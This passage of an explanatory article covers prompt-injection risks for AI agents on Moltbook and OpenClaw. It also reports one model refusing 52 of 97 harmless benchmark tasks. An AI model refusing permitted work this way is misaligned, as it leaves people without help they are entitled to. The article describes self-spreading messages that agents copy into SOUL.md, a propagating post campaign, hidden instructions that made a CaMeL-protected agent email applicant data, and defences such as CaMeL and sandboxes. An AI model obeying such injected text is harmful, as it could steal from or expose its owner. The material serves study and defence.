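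Several of these messages spread well when agents talked in pairs. After each conversation, an agent lost its history and kept only its files, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character and which OpenClaw loads at every start. An agent that had copied the message into SOUL.md infected its next partner 55% of the time. The outcome depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of the action messages, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

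The researchers then built a local imitation of Moltbook called Clawstagram, where a message had to travel through posts. A new agent read a feed with the hostile post at the top. If it saved the message to its files, the researchers cleared its context, moved the site's clock forward two hours, and let it post again. They then tested the next agent with that post. After long searches with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, they found no message that infected this second agent, even when they made the content harmless.

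Agents trusted social media posts less than direct messages, and the other posts distracted them. Agents that accepted a message tended to rewrite it. One post invited newcomers to a "Welcome Ritual" of creating a file and adding a note to SOUL.md, but the agent that accepted it wrote an essay about consciousness in which the instructions were barely recognisable. The only partial success came from an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md directly. With this script, Gemini 3 Flash passed the infection on about 60% of the time over one hop.

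Clawstagram had few agents, and some recognised the names from their previous visit, which may have made them less inclined to repeat the message. The researchers still think spreading was easier there than it would be on Moltbook. They also searched real Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026 and found about 2,000, by some 400 authors, that were designed to spread themselves. In the most prominent case, a post told agents to write in a forum called m/askmoltys, copy the invitation into their future posts and save the rule in memory. Seven synchronised accounts produced most of the traffic. Some other agents reposted the invitation, but they stopped soon after the seven did.

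Those reposts are some of the best evidence from the live site that agents obeyed an instruction in a post, although their owners could have told them to join in. Even an instruction that doesn't spread further can still harm the first agent that reads it. A thief who wants Ana's mail needs only her assistant to obey, and can try again with another post because any post on Moltbook can reach any agent.

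In the main experiments, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agent's standing instructions gave near-total immunity. The researchers tried more than 150 further messages against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the warning in place, and none spread beyond the first agent. In a few runs, however, that agent carried out the requested action and refused only to pass the message on, so its owner would still have suffered the damage.

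In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had much more success with OpenClaw agents. Their attack infected agents in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models and spread over as many as five hops. The infected agents worked in shared chat channels and could send a target repeated follow-up messages, whereas a Moltbook post has to succeed in a crowded feed without either advantage.

### Has anyone been robbed?

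As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone using a Moltbook post to steal from an agent's owner. Tech Policy Press' *surprise the one being ripped off by your ai agent is you* comes closest, saying that "actual money was lost", but the passage covers prompt injections, malicious skills and a cryptocurrency token that crashed after reaching a market value of $93 million. It does not identify an owner who lost money because an agent obeyed a post, and people can lose money on a token without anyone hijacking their assistant. Irregular's warning about unauthorised spending concerns what could happen.

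The evidence of leaks is firmer. Brach and colleagues found keys and passwords on public pages, and if these were genuine, anyone could have copied them. The data cannot show whether a hostile post prompted the agents to publish them.

Agents may also give away private information without an attacker. In an experiment in *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents replied in a shared thread to a prompt that asked for nothing sensitive. Early replies still included details such as a name, an employer or health information, and later agents followed with family and personal history. Under social pressure, agents leaked such details even when they had explicit instructions to remove them.

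A large wave of thefts would probably have led victims to complain, so the lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that there was no such wave. It is much weaker evidence against a few thefts that drew little attention, since victims would struggle to trace them to a post.

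## What should agents be allowed to do, and who should make agent networks safe?

Nobody in the debate over Moltbook denies that a stranger's post could make an assistant like Ana's act against its owner, but people disagree about who should prevent this. Owners could keep their agents off Moltbook or give them less access, developers could build agents differently, and the company that runs the forum could police it.

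### Staying away

Andrej Karpathy first called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, he later called it "a dumpster fire" and told people not to run such software on their computers. He had tried it only in an isolated environment and said, "even then I was scared".

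Karpathy's two views are compatible, because an experiment can be worth watching and still be too dangerous to run at home. Fortune (2026) described Karpathy as backtracking, but it also reported that late on 30 January, two days after the launch, he was already warning of "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale". In the same period he argued that a network of agents this large was unprecedented and that its later effects were hard to anticipate.

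The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenClaw "a disaster waiting to happen". In UnHerd, he contrasted it with the isolation of iPhone apps and called it "a weaponized aerosol". His main argument comes from the security researcher Nathan Hamiel. A phone stops a game from reading a banking app's data, and a browser stops one website's code from reading another's pages. These barriers do little against an assistant that acts as its owner and has the owner's access to everything.

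An OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow said the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not understand how to run a command line. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

Willison gave the best reply. He thought the value people were getting from OpenClaw was "hard to ignore". One assistant had bought its owner a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. Another received a voice message, converted the file, found an OpenAI API key and used it to transcribe the message. An assistant that can find and use a key to finish a job for its owner could do the same for a hostile post, so the usefulness and the danger are hard to separate. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it.

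Willison expected owners to take bigger risks because of the normalization of deviance, in which each uneventful week makes the danger seem smaller. Ana's assistant could make 336 half-hourly visits to Moltbook in a week. If none of them caused a leak, she could reasonably rule out a leak rate much above 1% per visit, but not a rate of one in a thousand, which would mean a leak about every three weeks. A week without a leak is also weaker evidence of safety than a shuttle flight without an accident, because an attacker can wait until there is something worth stealing.

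*How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, a company that knows the risks well. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The company separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, and credits safeguards and training with steadily reducing the likelihood. That may be right, but people drifting into danger would also believe that the risk had fallen.

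### Limiting what an agent can reach

If owners are going to use these assistants anyway, they can at least limit the damage.

| Measure | What it protects | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate computer | Files and saved passwords on the owner's main computer | Every account connected to the assistant |
| Sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software | Files and programs outside the sandbox | Connected accounts and anything inside the sandbox |
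| Narrow account access | Whatever the login does not allow, such as sending mail with a read-only login | Whatever the login does allow, including reading private mail |
| Human approval | Actions that wait for the owner's consent | Actions that need no approval, and those approved out of habit |

Willison objected that people still connected their Mac Minis to their private email, and the same objection applies to sandboxes. Irregular therefore recommends combining sandboxes with short-lived logins that allow few actions, and with approval for sensitive operations. For example, Ana could give her assistant a login for only a folder of newsletters. A successful attack would then expose her newsletters, but the assistant could no longer answer her personal mail.

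Requiring approval fits poorly with the heartbeat, which is meant to let the assistant work while its owner is away. If the assistant tries to send an email at three in the morning, the email has to wait until Ana wakes up unless she has approved such emails in advance.

Irregular also proposes that each skill come with a list of the permissions it needs. A weather skill could contact one weather service but not write files, and the software would block anything else. A Moltbook skill could have access only to Moltbook. But Ana's assistant also has a mail skill that can search her mailbox. To block searches prompted by a Moltbook post, the software would have to distinguish them from searches Ana requested, which is difficult when the model receives her requests and the posts as one stream of text.

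### Redesigning the agent

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to keep the two apart in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant between two language models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains CaMeL using a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

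1. A privileged model reads the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to fetch the email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
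4. The interpreter labels the address with its source. A stranger could have written the email, so the address counts as untrusted, as does anything derived from it.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against a security policy. If the address is one the owner trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the owner or refuse.

A hostile email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email. But the email can still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address. In Willison's original design, the message would then go to the attacker, so CaMeL adds the labels and the policy check.

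Writing and maintaining the policies is a burden. If they are strict, the assistant keeps asking for permission, and tired owners start approving every request. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when he was jet-lagged.

Strict policies also make the assistant less useful. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, with three attempts at each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL succeeded in 32 of 48 attempts without policy checks and 18 with them. With a second model, successes fell from 34 to 18. They fell because some tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, and the policies forbid using untrusted text that way. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate of the drop.

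Planning ahead makes agents fail more tasks even without policies, because the model must write a program to handle data it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* on 112 professional tasks that several agents carried out together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models may reduce this loss further, but they will not remove the loss caused by policies, which forbid the same actions however capable the model is.

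Very small models can fail altogether. *CapLite* (2026) reports one case in which CaMeL called a small model 30 times without using any tools. This matters to owners who run a model on their own computer for privacy.

Other safe designs also limit what agents can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which Willison quotes, describes patterns that deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". Many people install OpenClaw because it will attempt such tasks.

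In January 2026 Willison still considered CaMeL the most promising approach, but he hadn't seen a convincing implementation. By late 2026 researchers had built several related systems. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, practises its program on artificial data first and can mark in advance which untrusted data it will accept. With GPT-5.2 it succeeded in 36 of 48 attempts at the banking tasks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. CapLite adapts the approach to small models, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds formal checks on the plan before it runs. Ana couldn't install any of these research systems as an assistant in place of OpenClaw.

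### Why CaMeL would not make Moltbook safe

CaMeL is built on the assumption that the owner's request determines what the assistant does and that outside text only supplies information. Moltbook breaks this assumption because its skill instructs the assistant to download heartbeat.md and follow it. If CaMeL treats the file as untrusted, the assistant cannot follow it and the visit fails. If Ana declares the file trusted, whoever controls Moltbook's server can choose the assistant's actions.

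Garby and colleagues encountered the same problem in their tests. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, CaMeL twice wrote a program that could turn instructions in the file into tool calls, and the attack succeeded. Randori's two failures came from a task to make a payment by following instructions in a text file, which the attacker had replaced. CaMeL's designers place this kind of attack outside their threat model. Labelling an instruction as coming from the file does not help, because the owner has asked the agent to obey the file.

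Ana could still get some protection by writing the routine herself. Her program could fetch the latest posts, have a quarantined model draft a comment, and send the comment only to Moltbook. A hostile post might make the comment foolish, but it could not give an attacker access to her mailbox. Moltbook could no longer change the assistant's behaviour by editing heartbeat.md, which is a reasonable trade-off.

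This would not protect her from false information. In a CapLite test, an injection in a travel review was meant only to add a sentence to the agent's final answer. CapLite made no changes on the attacker's behalf, but the injection still affected the answer.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. In the applicant database, they hid an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary, with the hidden instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the data.

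Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a benchmark with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with separate channels. The remedy suits a company that runs all the agents in a hierarchy. But Moltbook's agents belong to thousands of strangers, and no agent there should give instructions to another, so Ana's assistant should treat every post as data.

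### Making the forum safer

Moltbook's owners can act on all the agents at once, for example through identity checks, while an agent's owner can't. On 6 June 2026 the site reported 206,839 agents with verified human owners out of 2,895,874 registered, or about 7%. Verification makes it easier to ban the person behind a hostile account, but posts from verified accounts can still be unsafe for agents to read.

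In February 2026 Moltbook introduced a test meant to admit only agents. Before publishing, an account must solve a lobster-themed maths puzzle written in scrambled text, within a time limit that is much easier for a language model to meet than for a person. People can still pass with a language model's help, and a post that passes can be as hostile as any other.

Rate limits would do more against spam than against a careful attacker, who needs few posts as long as agents see them. A limit on each account would have stopped the campaign that published 4,999 copies of a slogan in one minute. The limit would also need to apply to each owner, or a spammer could spread the posts over many accounts.

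Moderators could also filter hostile posts. Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the 1% that gets through. A filter that caught 99% of the 3,378 posts that 10a Labs classed as malicious would have missed about 34. Stricter filters would also block more legitimate posts. ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill store, has already wrongly flagged legitimate skills. In ClawHub's first days of wide attention, researchers found 14 fake skills there that posed as cryptocurrency tools and infected computers (Fortune, 2026). ClawHub later used automated flags. According to OpenClaw, the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation issues in one month, and about 460 of these were appeals from authors whose skills the system had wrongly flagged.

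Irregular's analysts write that Moltbook "is not the root cause of this risk" but a clear public example of it. They have a good case, since closing Moltbook would still leave Ana's assistant open to hostile email.

The forum still has duties. Wiz criticised Moltbook for having no real safeguards against one person creating a huge number of agents. Irregular itself compares the site to an "opt-in botnet", a network of computers that an attacker could use to knock services offline or hide the source of internet traffic. Ana's consent to a risk to her own mailbox does not cover the people such a network might attack. Only Moltbook can remove a hostile post for every reader, cancel stolen tokens and protect the server that supplies heartbeat.md.

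### What the people in charge said and changed

Matt Schlicht has said little publicly about security beyond his reply to O'Reilly's offer of help. Neither Moltbook nor OpenClaw immediately answered Fortune's questions about the exposed database, according to Roytburg.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a Cisco conference in February that Moltbook might be a passing fad but OpenClaw was not. Later that month Peter Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. When Meta bought Moltbook in March, a spokesperson said the team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs and spoke of "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". Before the purchase, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had said he did not find Moltbook particularly interesting, though he was amused by people sneaking in to pose as bots.

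Steinberger has given the fullest answer to critics. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on OpenClaw's blog, he concedes that nothing which can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins "is safe by default", but argues that public scrutiny has sped up improvements to OpenClaw's security. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 security reports, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Some of these only described the agent running commands, which it is designed to do.

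He lists repairs to login checks, sandboxes and command approval, and says the developers moved credentials out of prompts and logs. These are improvements, but they mostly address conventional software flaws. The post does not mention Moltbook or prompt injection.

Steinberger also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, for which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says they disabled the guardrails and then presented the failures as what ordinary users would get. He writes that OpenClaw is for "one trusted person per agent", and that people who share an agent also share its access. OpenClaw's security guidance is similar. That is a fair answer about strangers who talk to an agent directly, but on Moltbook strangers can reach Ana's assistant through the feed even if she is its only user.

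OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, has a similar gap. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the setup program now refuses to expose the assistant to a network without a login. The release also lets several people share a session, but its developers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary. OpenClaw 2.0 does not turn on the sandbox automatically.

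By late November, OpenClaw's *Security* was telling owners that they were "in good shape" on the default settings. On a regular installation, the assistant accepts connections only from its own computer, and most chat channels give an unknown sender a pairing code instead of processing the message. These defaults limit who can talk to the assistant, but they don't limit what it reads on the web. An agent with the messaging tool can also send messages across conversations and services by default, which an attacker could use if their post persuaded the agent to leak something.

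### Attacks on agents in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, strong models resisted known prompt injections much better than older ones, but nobody had solved the problem. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues published in October, while 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and 36.1% against GPT-4.1. Low rates don't always mean good judgement, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a rate of only 2.1% but completed just 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacks. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score does not make it immune, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large test had some success against every leading model it covered.
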